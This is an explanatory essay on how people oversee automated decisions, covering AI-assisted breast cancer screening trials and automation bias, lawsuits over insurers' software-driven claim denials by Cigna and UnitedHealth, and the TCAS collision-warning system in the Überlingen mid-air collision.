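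The same sums apply if software replaces one of the radiologists. Suppose the software is worse than a radiologist and misses 30% of cancers.

| Who checks the scan | Cancers missed per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| One radiologist | 200 |
| Two radiologists, independent | 40 |
| Two radiologists, the second following half of the first one's wrong all-clears | 120 |
| Software and a radiologist, independent | 60 |
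| Software, then a radiologist who follows half of its wrong all-clears | 180 |

A mediocre machine that reads independently is therefore a more useful second reader than a better-trained colleague who defers. But if the radiologist defers to the machine, the pair is hardly better than one radiologist alone. The table leaves out the benefit of deferring when the other reader is right, which matters a good deal in practice. A radiologist who takes a correct warning seriously finds a cancer she would otherwise have missed.

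### Where the software can go

A screening programme can use software to sort the scans so that only the riskier ones get two human readers, to act as one of the two readers, or to mark suspicious areas on the image for a radiologist to examine.

Karin Dembrower and colleagues in Stockholm tested AI software as a reader in the ScreenTrustCAD study. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, reports that one radiologist with AI did about as well as two radiologists and raised fewer false alarms. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the study also added the software to two radiologists, who read without seeing its results. Any scan above a set risk score went to a consensus conference, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This setup is close to the independent arrangement in the table.

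### The MASAI trial

The best evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that combined sorting with marking. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women, screened between April 2021 and December 2022, to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading without AI, and left 19 of them out of the analysis (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*).

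In the AI arm, software called Transpara scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which were about 7% of the total. The software flagged the riskiest 1%, and radiologists were instructed to recall the women whose scans were flagged unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. It also marked suspicious areas on scans that scored 8 or higher. The radiologists saw the score from the start but were told to turn on the marks only at the end of their reading. Before each session, they rolled a die to decide which arm's scans to read.

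Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the final results a year later in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. They counted interval cancers, which appear between screenings or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

| | AI-supported | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
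| False alarms among recalls | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Consensus meetings | 2,023 | 1,958 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women not recalled) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost no extra false alarms. At the 50 scans an hour that Lång and colleagues assume, the 48,444 avoided readings would have taken a radiologist about 970 hours.

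The interval cancers are the most important result, because they include the cancers that screening missed. A missed cancer usually comes to light eventually, and a cancer registry records it whether or not anyone suspects a mistake, which is an advantage over Utah's prescription renewals. The rate was 12% lower in the AI arm, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so the difference could easily be chance. The trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging (2026) nonetheless reported it as a reduction. The researchers had set out to show that AI would not increase interval cancers by more than 20%, and the upper limit of 18% narrowly met that target.

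The benefit of the extra detections is less clear. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but the rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers (roughly 82 against 93). Double reading may have caught some of the others at the next screening, in which case the women benefit from earlier treatment, but some may never have caused harm. Reassuringly, both arms had the same number of low-grade in situ cancers, which are confined to the milk ducts and are the least likely to become dangerous. Among invasive cancers, though, the largest increase was in the lowest grade (100 against 67). If the software mostly finds dangerous tumours early, the AI arm should have fewer advanced cancers at later screenings.

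The AI arm didn't have independent readers, as Lång and colleagues wanted the scores to influence the radiologists. They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms if they knew cancer was rare among low-scoring scans, and to miss fewer tumours if they knew it was common among high-scoring ones. In the first 80,000 women, radiologists detected one cancer for every 14 scans that scored 10, and one for every 5,000 that scored 1 to 7. Hernström and colleagues contrast MASAI's 29% gain with gains of 4–5% in two earlier studies, from Sweden and Hungary, where AI mainly sent extra cases to a consensus meeting or a further reading. Different software may explain part of the gap, but radiologists probably gained more from seeing good advice than they lost by following bad advice.

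The comparison also slightly favours AI, because the second radiologist in the control arm could see the first one's assessment. A programme with independent readers, like Germany's, might gain less from the same software. The trial used one reading centre, one make of mammography machine and one version of Transpara, and most of the radiologists had years of experience. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, concludes that each new programme should validate the software on its own scans. It finds good support for AI as a second reader, but not for AI that works without a radiologist.

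MASAI's organisers are keeping the mammograms so that they can run later versions of the software on them and compare the results with what happened to the women. This lets them review each update unusually well before launch, but the comparison can't show how radiologists would respond to the new version's scores, which is a large part of what the trial measured.

### Routine screening in Germany

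Eisemann and colleagues studied AI in ordinary practice at 12 German sites. Two radiologists still read every scan, and the 119 radiologists taking part chose for each scan whether to use the software. At least one radiologist used it for 260,739 women, and neither did for another 201,079. The software tagged the least suspicious scans as normal. It also had a "safety net", which raised an alert if a radiologist had judged a scan normal but the software rated it highly suspicious. The radiologist could then change the reading or reject the alert.

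After statistical adjustment, screening detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, a difference of 17.6%, and the recall rate was slightly lower with AI. These results depend heavily on the adjustment, because radiologists tended to use the software on different kinds of scan from those they read without it. Before adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0, and the recall rate was higher with AI. More than half of the adjusted gain came from in situ cancers. Some of the researchers work for Vara, which makes the software. MASAI is better evidence that AI improves detection, but the German study shows more about how radiologists and software correct each other.

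The safety net raised 2,233 alerts, of which radiologists accepted 1,077. Of the women concerned, 204 had cancer. The second radiologist might have found some of these cancers anyway, so the number found only because of an alert is probably smaller. Radiologists also found 20 cancers among the 154,891 scans that the software had tagged as normal, which was possible only because they still read those scans.

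The alert appeared only after a radiologist had given her own verdict, but the normal tag appeared before she read the scan. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on scans tagged as normal and 30 seconds on scans without a tag. They may have read the tagged scans faster because those scans were easier, or because the tag led them to expect a normal result.

Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the scans tagged as normal, the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls would have fallen by 15%. But the calculation can't include cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed. Leaving scans tagged as normal unread would also remove the only people who could notice if an update made the software worse at recognising a normal scan.

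### How wrong suggestions affect radiologists

The classic experiment on automation bias in mammography is by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). As *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts, they asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, showing them suggestions that appeared to come from an AI system. Twelve of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

When the suggestion was right, radiologists at all three levels of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right about 20% of the time, the moderately experienced 25% and the most experienced 46%. If the most experienced would otherwise have rated about 82% correctly, they must have followed the wrong suggestion in roughly 45% of the cases they would have got right on their own. So it is plausible to assume that even an expert follows a wrong answer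 half the time. That rate may be too high for real screening, where a patient's health is at stake and the choice is between recall and no recall rather than between neighbouring categories.

A 2025 experiment found that false AI warnings swayed inexperienced readers but not very experienced ones. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI falsely warned of an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery. Without AI, the inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings, but with the false warnings they did so in only 7. The very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 both with and without the warnings. The experiment had so few readers that it is weak evidence that experts are immune to false warnings.

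Radiologists in training may also become more confident for the wrong reason, by trusting the AI's second opinion without looking at the image again. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) reports why trainees revised their mammogram readings after seeing the AI's output. When they changed the rating itself, it was sometimes because they had spotted something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, it was mainly because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement.

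In real screening, radiologists do overrule the software, at least when it raises an alarm. The MASAI radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women in the riskiest 1%, despite their instructions, and the German radiologists rejected about half of the safety-net alerts. Overruling an alarm leaves a record, so a programme can monitor it. When a radiologist passes a tumour because the software gave it a low score, the log looks the same as for a correct reading until the cancer appears. Lång and colleagues saw no harmful automation bias in MASAI, but they based this on the fact that false alarms had not increased. They also warn that radiologists may come to rely on AI too much once trials have shown that it is safe. Interval cancers would reveal such over-reliance only a year or two later.

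### How jurors judge a radiologist who overruled the software

A radiologist also has a personal reason to agree with the AI, because if she dismisses its warning and the patient has the disease, the warning may become evidence against her. Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested this with more than 1,300 members of the public, who acted as jurors in two invented lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed a stroke patient's brain bleed, and in the other, a chest abnormality in a patient who later died.

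Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that, for the brain bleed, 56% of participants sided with the patient when AI was not mentioned. That share was 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it, although the radiologist had made the same mistake each time. When both had missed the bleed and participants learned how often the AI wrongly clears a scan, the share siding with the patient fell from half to a third.

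Under the test of reasonableness, jurors are right to consider the AI's warning, because the radiologist had it at the time. But they see only the one warning that turned out to be correct, not the many false ones. Among the first 80,000 women in MASAI, 490 scans got the highest-risk flag, and screening confirmed cancer in only 136 of them. A radiologist may well be right to dismiss such a flag, but only mistaken dismissals lead to lawsuits. Hindsight made these cases difficult even before AI. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes Leonard Berlin's point that once someone has shown jurors an abnormality, it is hard to convince them that a trained radiologist should be excused for missing it.

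In 2026 the same group tested whether the order of reading matters. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that 282 mock jurors considered a case in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. Nearly 75% found that she had failed in her duty of care when she looked at the scan only once, after the AI's warning, compared with 53% when she looked once before the warning and again after it. She was wrong in both versions, so the jurors presumably gave her credit for forming her own opinion and then reconsidering it.

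Neither experiment predicts real verdicts, as AJMC (2026) notes of the second. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with one another, and most malpractice claims settle before trial. The effect may also depend on the kind of decision. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, asked 2,808 people about a cancer patient harmed by her dose of chemotherapy. They included 248 German doctors because German courts rely heavily on medical experts. When the AI advised the standard dose, the doctors rated accepting its advice at 6.03 for reasonableness on a seven-point scale, and rejecting it at 5.31. When the AI advised a non-standard dose, rejecting its advice made no meaningful difference to their ratings. A doctor who overrules software to follow an accepted guideline may therefore face little extra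 legal risk, but a radiologist usually has no such guideline and must rely on her own reading of the image.

Fear of a lawsuit could make radiologists recall women they believe to be healthy. Grayson Baird, who worked on both juror experiments, argues that this causes patients anxiety and leads to unnecessary tests. In MASAI, radiologists chose not to recall about 400 of the 655 women with the highest-risk flag. If fear of a lawsuit had made them recall all 655, recalls in the AI arm would have risen from 1,110 to about 1,510, an increase of 36%. Some of the extra recalls would have found cancers, but the trial's low rate of false alarms depended on radiologists' willingness to disagree with the software.

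A hospital can make it safer for a radiologist to disagree with the software by having her record her own reading before she sees its output. This keeps her first judgement independent and gives her evidence that she took care if she later rejects a warning. The hospital should also track what happens to patients whose warnings radiologists dismissed. If 10 of 400 such patients turned out to have cancer, for example, a court could weigh her mistake in one of those cases against the 390 in which her colleagues were right to dismiss the warning.

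## Doctors' sign-off on automated insurance denials

In two US cases, patients claim that health insurers' doctors signed off on software's refusals with almost no review. The insurers deny this, and neither case has reached trial.

### How an insurer decides what is necessary

US health plans generally pay only for care that is medically necessary, meaning roughly that accepted medical standards support it for the patient's condition. Insurers write policies that define this for particular tests and treatments. Cigna, for example, considers one kind of pelvic ultrasound necessary to investigate a suspected disease or to monitor a woman at increased risk of certain cancers. An insurer may apply its policy before treatment (prior authorisation) or afterwards, when the bill arrives.

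When a claim looks doubtful, a nurse typically screens it, then a doctor employed by the insurer, called a medical director, decides whether to approve it. Regulators told ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, that they expect medical directors to examine the patient's records, consult the coverage policy and use their own expertise before denying a claim.

Many states require a clinical peer to make some of these decisions, particularly on appeal. They usually define a clinical peer as a licensed professional in the same or a similar specialty as those who normally treat the condition. California's older rule on refusals is looser and requires only a licensed professional "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues involved".

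The patient's own doctor can often request a peer-to-peer call, in which she explains the case to the insurer's doctor by phone and can supply facts missing from the claim form. If the insurer still refuses, the patient can appeal to the insurer, and a different reviewer should reconsider the case from the beginning. After that, the patient can usually ask for an outside reviewer.

Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, went through most of this over a $350 blood test. The test, in autumn 2021, confirmed that he was deficient in vitamin D, but Cigna refused to pay because it considered the test unnecessary. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal on the grounds that his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found it justified, and Cigna paid.

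### What Cigna's doctors did

Cigna had refused van Terheyden's claim through a process called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". It uses a list of the tests and procedures Cigna accepts for particular illnesses. If the list doesn't include a test or procedure for the diagnosis on the claim, the system marks the claim for refusal and a medical director signs off.

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported from internal documents that Cigna's doctors had signed off on more than 300,000 automated denials in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit 50 denials. Alan Muney, who led the team that designed the process, said that no doctor or nurse reviewed these cases.

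Cigna disputes this account. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna's lawyers call the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but don't give another figure. They write that PxDx speeds up the approval of covered care and sends mismatched claims to medical directors, who agree to a refusal after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information. Cigna (2024) earlier described PxDx as a check on whether a patient's plan covers a treatment. The company also points out that this check happens after patients have had the care, so a refusal affects only who pays.

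Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". It is much simpler than the systems that read mammograms, and its logic is easy to check, because anyone with the coverage policy can see whether the policy accepts a test for a given diagnosis. But PxDx only matches codes, so it can't take account of anything else, as a doctor who opens the file can. The doctor who upheld van Terheyden's refusal cited his records, but the outside reviewer still rejected the decision.

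The average of 1.2 seconds doesn't by itself prove that the doctors used no judgement. If 500 claims all pair the same test with the same unlisted diagnosis, a doctor could spend ten minutes deciding whether the rule is sound, refuse all 500, and average 1.2 seconds per claim. This is probably the best defence of refusing claims in batches, but it holds only if the patients are alike in every relevant way, and the doctor can't know that without opening their files.

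The number of refusals per doctor is harder to explain. One medical director refused 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022, according to a Cigna spreadsheet that ProPublica saw. If she worked 2,000 hours a year, she had about 333 hours in those two months, or less than ten seconds per claim even if she did nothing else. This limit doesn't depend on the 1.2-second figure, but it does depend on the spreadsheet, which former Cigna doctors said counted refusals. Cigna didn't answer ProPublica's detailed questions about the numbers.

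### What it would cost to read each file

The two ways of working require very different amounts of time:

300,000 claims × 1.2 seconds = 360,000 seconds = 100 hours

300,000 claims × 5 minutes = 1,500,000 minutes = 25,000 hours

If doctors spent five minutes on each claim, Cigna would need about 75 of them working full-time for those two months. Assuming a doctor costs $150 an hour, the reviews would cost $3.75 million, or $12.50 a claim.

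Whether that is expensive depends on what the insurer saves by refusing. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list. It had been paying for every such test without review. ProPublica reports that Cigna expected to refuse more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. Cigna added the test, although it acknowledged in a presentation that patients would have a "negative customer experience".

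| Review of each refused claim | Assumed cost per claim | Yearly cost for 17,800 claims | Left of the $2.4 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds of a doctor's time | $0.05 | $890 | Almost all |
| Five minutes of a doctor's time | $12.50 | $222,500 | About $2.2 million |
| Full conventional handling | $200 | $3.56 million | A loss of about $1.2 million |

Requiring doctors to spend five minutes on each file would therefore cost Cigna less than a tenth of what it saves on this test. But former executives told ProPublica that a conventional denial, in which a nurse screens the claim and a doctor reviews it, costs a few hundred dollars. If a denial cost $200, paying for the test would be cheaper, which is why Cigna used to pay many small claims without reviewing them.

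A strict duty to read might thus lead insurers to stop refusing small claims. Patients who needed the tests would benefit, but everyone's premiums would also pay for useless ones. Muney says that PxDx has saved Cigna billions of dollars and that manual review would require hiring many more doctors. He may be right, but neither point is evidence of how many refusals were correct.

### The ruling on "pushing the button"

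The main decision so far in the Californian lawsuit over PxDx is the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). When ruling on a motion to dismiss, a judge must generally accept the patients' factual allegations as true and decide whether they would amount to a breach of the law. The ruling therefore doesn't establish what Cigna's doctors did.

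The patients alleged that Cigna's policies promised a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna replied that its doctors did decide, because they used the system. Judge Dale Drozd rejected this, holding that the promise can't plausibly mean that an algorithm may decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He added that, on the facts alleged, Cigna had also broken California's rule that only a competent licensed professional may refuse care as unnecessary, and that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request couldn't even oversee the algorithm.

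Cigna won on other points. Drozd dismissed all six patients' claims for benefits because none had identified plan terms that entitled them to payment. Three of the six also couldn't sue over PxDx, because Cigna produced evidence that it had refused their claims in other ways and they had no evidence to counter it. Patients can't easily tell which process Cigna used to refuse their claims. Another of the six had received a letter in 2016 that mentioned PxDx, but he says he learned only from the 2023 article that Cigna was using it on patients' claims.

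The surviving complaint is mainly about the review, separate from whether Cigna owed the money. That seems to me the right reading of the promise, because a patient who was promised a doctor's decision has lost something even if a careful doctor would also have denied the claim.

Drozd also concluded that federal law on employee benefits didn't override California's rule, partly because the rule changes what insurers and customers may agree on. Californians can no longer get a lower premium by accepting decisions from "anyone or anything" other than a licensed professional.

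Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents by August 2026. Under the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two remaining patients would ask on 29 October to represent everyone whose claims Cigna refused in this way.

### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The second dispute concerns nH Predict, a tool that forecasts how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth uses it for patients in skilled nursing facilities. Refusing to cover this care is more serious than refusing to cover a blood test, because the insurer may stop paying while the patient is still in the facility. The patient then has to leave, pay for the care or appeal quickly.

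Patients suing UnitedHealth allege that it used nH Predict in place of doctors to end their coverage. UnitedHealth says the tool doesn't make coverage decisions. Humana faces a similar lawsuit over its use of nH Predict.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) summarizes the rulings so far in the UnitedHealth case. Judge John Tunheim found that federal law overrode several of the patients' claims, but he allowed two to continue, for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith. As with Cigna, the case now depends on what the insurer promised about the review. UnitedHealth had told members in its documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions.

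UnitedHealth wanted to settle first whether it had used nH Predict in place of doctors for the patients named in the lawsuit. The court refused, and in March 2026 it ordered the company to hand over much broader evidence. This includes documents on whether nH Predict's designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, how much money UnitedHealth expected to save, how the company evaluated and paid the staff who recommended care, and what its internal AI Review Board did.

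But the court denied the patients the source code, data and rules behind the tool, so their experts probably can't rerun it on altered cases, as an investigator ideally would. That would be a serious gap if the dispute were over the accuracy of the forecasts. It matters less for establishing whether doctors made the decisions, since staff instructions and pay targets may be better evidence of that than the code.

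The order also cites a 2024 Senate investigation, which reported that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The court mentioned this to explain why older documents were relevant. The reported increase doesn't show that the software caused it or that the additional denials were wrong.

Among other things, the patients want to recover the extra premium they say members paid for a plan that didn't deliver what it promised. According to *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), UnitedHealth was trying in August to add a new defence against that theory. By then, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota had moved the deadline for the patients' experts on class certification to 14 September (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026), so a trial is still some way off.

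A doctor who reads the whole file may still defer to nH Predict. If she sees a 16-day forecast before she reads the file, automation bias may lead her to look for reasons to end coverage after 16 days. UnitedHealth could test for this, as with Canada's benefits officers, by having other doctors decide a sample of the same cases without seeing the forecast.

### What reversals on appeal can show

The patients suing UnitedHealth allege that more than 90% of appealed refusals were reversed, and they treat this as the tool's error rate. But appealed refusals are almost certainly not typical of all refusals, so their reversal rate is not a reliable measure of the tool's error rate.

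PBS reports, citing federal data, that insurers issued more than 49 million denials in 2021 and that customers appealed about 0.2% of them. If an insurer denies a million claims, patients appeal 2,000 and the insurer reverses 1,800, the reversal rate is 90%, but nobody has looked again at the other 998,000 denials.

If all the refusals that nobody appealed were correct, only 0.18% of refusals were wrong. If all of them were wrong, and the 200 the insurer upheld on appeal were right, 99.98% were wrong. The appeals alone are compatible with any rate in between. People with strong cases and helpful doctors are presumably more likely to appeal, so the true rate is probably well below 90%, but I don't see how anyone could calculate it from this.

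A low appeal rate isn't evidence that patients accept the refusals. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive, told ProPublica that insurers know when patients will "grumble but still write a check". Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx refusal. At that rate, patients would appeal 15,000 of 300,000 refusals, and nobody would reopen the other 285,000.

Reversals are also an imperfect measure of error among appealed cases. Cigna says its doctors will overturn a refusal when an appeal supplies information showing the test was necessary, but the first decision may have been reasonable given what the insurer had. Conversely, Cigna's own doctor upheld van Terheyden's refusal, so anyone who counted only internal appeals would have recorded it as correct.

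Outside clinical peers could estimate the share of wrong refusals to within about five percentage points by reviewing a random sample of 400, chosen regardless of whether the patient had appealed. Even at an hour a case, this would take 400 hours, far less than the 25,000 needed to read every file.

### What the state laws require

California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health plans from using only AI or other automated tools to decide medical necessity and requires human clinical review, according to an overview on Mondaq (2026), a site that publishes law firms' articles. Other states have followed with different wording. The table draws on California's older rule and on a survey of state legislation from April 2026, also on Mondaq (2026).

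| State measure | What the human must do | Would it forbid signing unread? |
|---|---|---|
| California, older rule and SB 1120 | A competent licensed professional decides, after clinical review | Yes, on Judge Drozd's reading of the older rule |
| Indiana HB 1271 (enacted) | Review the medical record before an automated tool alone downcodes a claim | Yes, but only for downcoding |
| Alabama SB 63 (enacted) | Weigh the AI's recommendation against the patient's circumstances and her doctor's advice | Yes |
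| Pennsylvania HB 1925 and SB 1113 (bills) | Review the records, document the assessment and judge independently of the AI | Yes, and it creates evidence |
| Louisiana SB 246 (bill) | A physician reviews all medical records and signs | Yes |
| Oklahoma HB 3675 (bill) | A qualified professional reviews the decision | Doubtful |

Downcoding means paying for a cheaper service than the one the doctor billed. Indiana's rule on it is narrow, and the reviewer can be any human employee or contractor. But the rule specifies which document the reviewer must look at, so an insurer whose staff saw only billing codes would clearly be in breach.

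Oklahoma's bill, as it stood in April 2026, required a qualified professional to review each decision but didn't require independent judgement or forbid reliance on the AI's output. A doctor who glanced at the codes and agreed could plausibly claim to have reviewed the case. The bill didn't explicitly require insurers to keep records either, but it let the state's insurance commissioner audit their use of AI at any time, which would in practice force them to keep some.

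Alabama's wording is better as written, since nobody can weigh a patient's circumstances without knowing them, but it may be no easier to enforce. The law also requires insurers to certify that they periodically review their AI tools, but reviewing the tools provides little evidence of whether a doctor read a particular file.

The Pennsylvania bills come closest to dealing with the problem, because a doctor would have to write down her assessment of each case. Even then, software could draft 300 assessments for her to approve in a batch, much as a doctor could approve prescription renewals in batches under California's AB 1979. Louisiana's bill adds a useful safeguard by barring an insurer from using AI again when a patient appeals because the insurer used it.

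The PxDx lawsuit suggests that patients' lack of information was a bigger obstacle than the lack of an AI law. The California rule that Drozd applied doesn't mention AI. Cigna had used PxDx for more than a decade before reporters obtained internal documents and revealed how quickly its doctors signed off on denials, and until then patients had little way of finding out.

### Medicare's own trial

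Medicare began testing AI in prior authorisation in January 2026, in a programme called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). The programme covers selected services in six states for patients in traditional Medicare, which has seldom required such approval. Private companies use AI to help screen the requests, and only a licensed clinician can refuse one.

The companies in WISeR earn a share of the spending they avert, which gives them a reason to refuse too much. The clinician's review is supposed to prevent that. Cigna's defence that nobody loses care wouldn't apply here, because these refusals come before treatment. Having doctors whom the companies don't pay check a random sample of refusals would be more valuable in WISeR than in most private plans.

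### Records that would expose an unread signature

An insurer's computers can easily record when a doctor opened a file, which documents she viewed, when she decided and how many other cases she decided in the same click. These records are much better evidence of neglect than of care. They can show that she never opened the file and so didn't read it, but even if the file was open for five minutes, she may not have read it.

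Regulators could start with a simpler check, counting each doctor's refusals and the hours the doctor spent on them. Cigna already sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had cleared. A regulator who saw that one doctor had made 121,000 refusals could have started asking questions without access to any patient's records.

The insurer should also keep the software's original recommendation alongside the doctor's final decision, to show how often she changed it. As with Utah's prescription renewals, a low rate of changes is ambiguous, and the insurer could plant errors in the queue to find out whether she reads the files.

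## Aircraft collision warnings that pilots must obey at once

A pilot on a collision course has about half a minute and needs most of it to move the aircraft, whereas an insurer's doctor could take five minutes over a file. Airliners therefore carry a system that orders the crew to climb or descend. The crew must obey without first checking whether the order is right, so experts have to review the system before anyone relies on it, or investigate after an accident.

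TCAS II, the second version of the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, follows fixed rules that engineers wrote by hand, so it isn't AI in the modern sense. But few other machines have issued binding instructions to trained professionals for so long.

### How two aircraft agree who climbs

TCAS II works independently of air traffic controllers. According to a booklet by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, it sends radio signals to all nearby aircraft. A device called a transponder, which also answers radar on the ground, replies automatically from each one, usually with its altitude. From a series of replies, the TCAS computer calculates how far away the other aircraft is and how fast the gap is closing. It then estimates how long the crew has:

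time to closest approach = distance / closing speed

Two jets 12 nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots, or 0.25 nautical miles a second, have 12 / 0.25 = 48 seconds before they meet. Time is a better measure of danger than distance, because a gap of three miles is comfortable for aircraft on parallel courses but lasts only 12 seconds if these two jets fly at each other. Dividing distance by closing speed can understate the danger when aircraft drift together slowly, so TCAS also alerts the crew if the aircraft come within a set distance.

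The first alert is a traffic advisory, which helps the pilots look for the other aircraft and prepares them for an order. At cruising height, it comes about 48 seconds before the closest approach. The order, called a resolution advisory, comes about 35 seconds before the closest approach. It can require the pilots to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed, but it never requires a turn.

TCAS chooses the direction that should leave more height between the aircraft. It assumes the pilot will react in about five seconds and then climb or descend at about 1,500 feet a minute, or 25 feet a second. With 35 seconds' warning, the aircraft has 30 seconds to move and covers roughly 750 feet of height. If the other aircraft moves the same distance in the opposite direction, they pass about 1,500 feet apart.

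When both aircraft have TCAS II, their computers coordinate over a data link. The first to choose a climb sends a message that rules out a climb for the other, which must then choose a descent. If both choose the same direction at once, the aircraft with the higher identification number switches. The pilots have no part in this exchange. A pilot who flies opposite to the order therefore disrupts a plan that the other crew is relying on.

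### What the FAA tested before making TCAS compulsory

Pilots have no time to review the basis of a collision warning before obeying it, like doctors using the urgent medical software that the FDA won't exempt from regulation. So the FAA tested the warning system, TCAS, for years before requiring it.

Developers ran millions of computer simulations, put pilots in simulators and flew prototypes. In 1982 Piedmont Airlines carried a prototype on about 900 hours of ordinary passenger flights. The pilots couldn't see its display, so observers could judge its orders without the risk that a crew would follow a bad one. In 1987 Piedmont flew another 1,200 hours with the display visible, and pilots were allowed to follow the orders. United and Northwest then flew about 4,500 more hours with near-final equipment.

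These trials totaled about 6,600 hours. By the 3/n rule from the Utah trial, even a perfect record over that many hours rules out only failure rates above about 1 in 2,200 hours. Collisions are far rarer than that, so the trials could show whether the orders made sense to pilots, but estimates of how many collisions TCAS would prevent had to come from simulations.

The FAA reports that TCAS should cut the number of near collisions to less than a tenth, but the same study found that it would also cause some that would not otherwise have happened. Requiring pilots to obey its instructions at once therefore relies on those instructions preventing more near collisions than they cause. The requirement makes sense only if pilots can't tell the rare bad instruction from the good ones in the time they have, which is probably true in most encounters.

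Congress made TCAS II compulsory after a 1986 collision over Cerritos, California. Use on airliners then revealed problems that the tests had missed. Studies had predicted that in 90% of cases an aircraft would need to move less than 300 feet to resolve a conflict, but pilots often moved much further and disrupted the controllers' plans. Pilots also sometimes moved in the wrong direction when they heard the order "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", which designers later changed to "Level off, level off". Most of these problems concerned how people reacted to the machine, which is hard to simulate.

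### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL Boeing 757 freighter approached each other at right angles over southern Germany. Both were at 36,000 feet and had TCAS II. They collided near the town of Überlingen, and all 71 people on board died. The main account is *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, the German accident investigation bureau.

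The table combines the BFU timeline with the intervals given by Learmount, an aviation journalist who reported on the flight recorders.

| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 43 | The controller orders a fast descent to 35,000 feet | |
| 36 | TCAS orders a climb, but the crew keeps descending | TCAS orders a descent and the crew obeys |
| 29 | The controller repeats his order | |
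| 22 | | TCAS orders a faster descent |
| 13 | | The crew tells the controller about its "TCAS descent" |
| 8 | TCAS orders a faster climb | |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

The controller also told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was ahead to their right, when it was to their left. He was working alone at two workstations and didn't take in the Boeing crew's message. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that investigators criticised Skyguide, his Swiss employer, more widely than anyone else. Skyguide accepted that it had not run its controller training and safety management properly.

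Neither the controller's order nor the TCAS orders alone would have caused a collision. The aircraft met about 1,100 feet below their original height, so if the Boeing had stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed well beneath it.

| | Tupolev climbs, as TCAS ordered | Tupolev descends, as the controller ordered |
|---|---|---|
| **Boeing descends, as TCAS ordered** | They move apart | They collide |
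| **Boeing stays level** | They move apart | The Boeing passes about 1,100 feet above |

An expert who examined either plan alone might well have approved it. The danger arose because one crew followed the controller while the other followed TCAS. Independent judgement, which helps in breast screening, can be fatal in a coordinated manoeuvre because each crew's safety depends on the other crew following TCAS too.

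### What pilots must do now

Before the accident, the international rules weren't clear enough about which order took priority. According to FlightGlobal, the BFU found that national regulators and equipment makers had interpreted them differently. Many American pilots already put TCAS first. *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, on the pilots' website Code7700, notes that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) now agrees with them.

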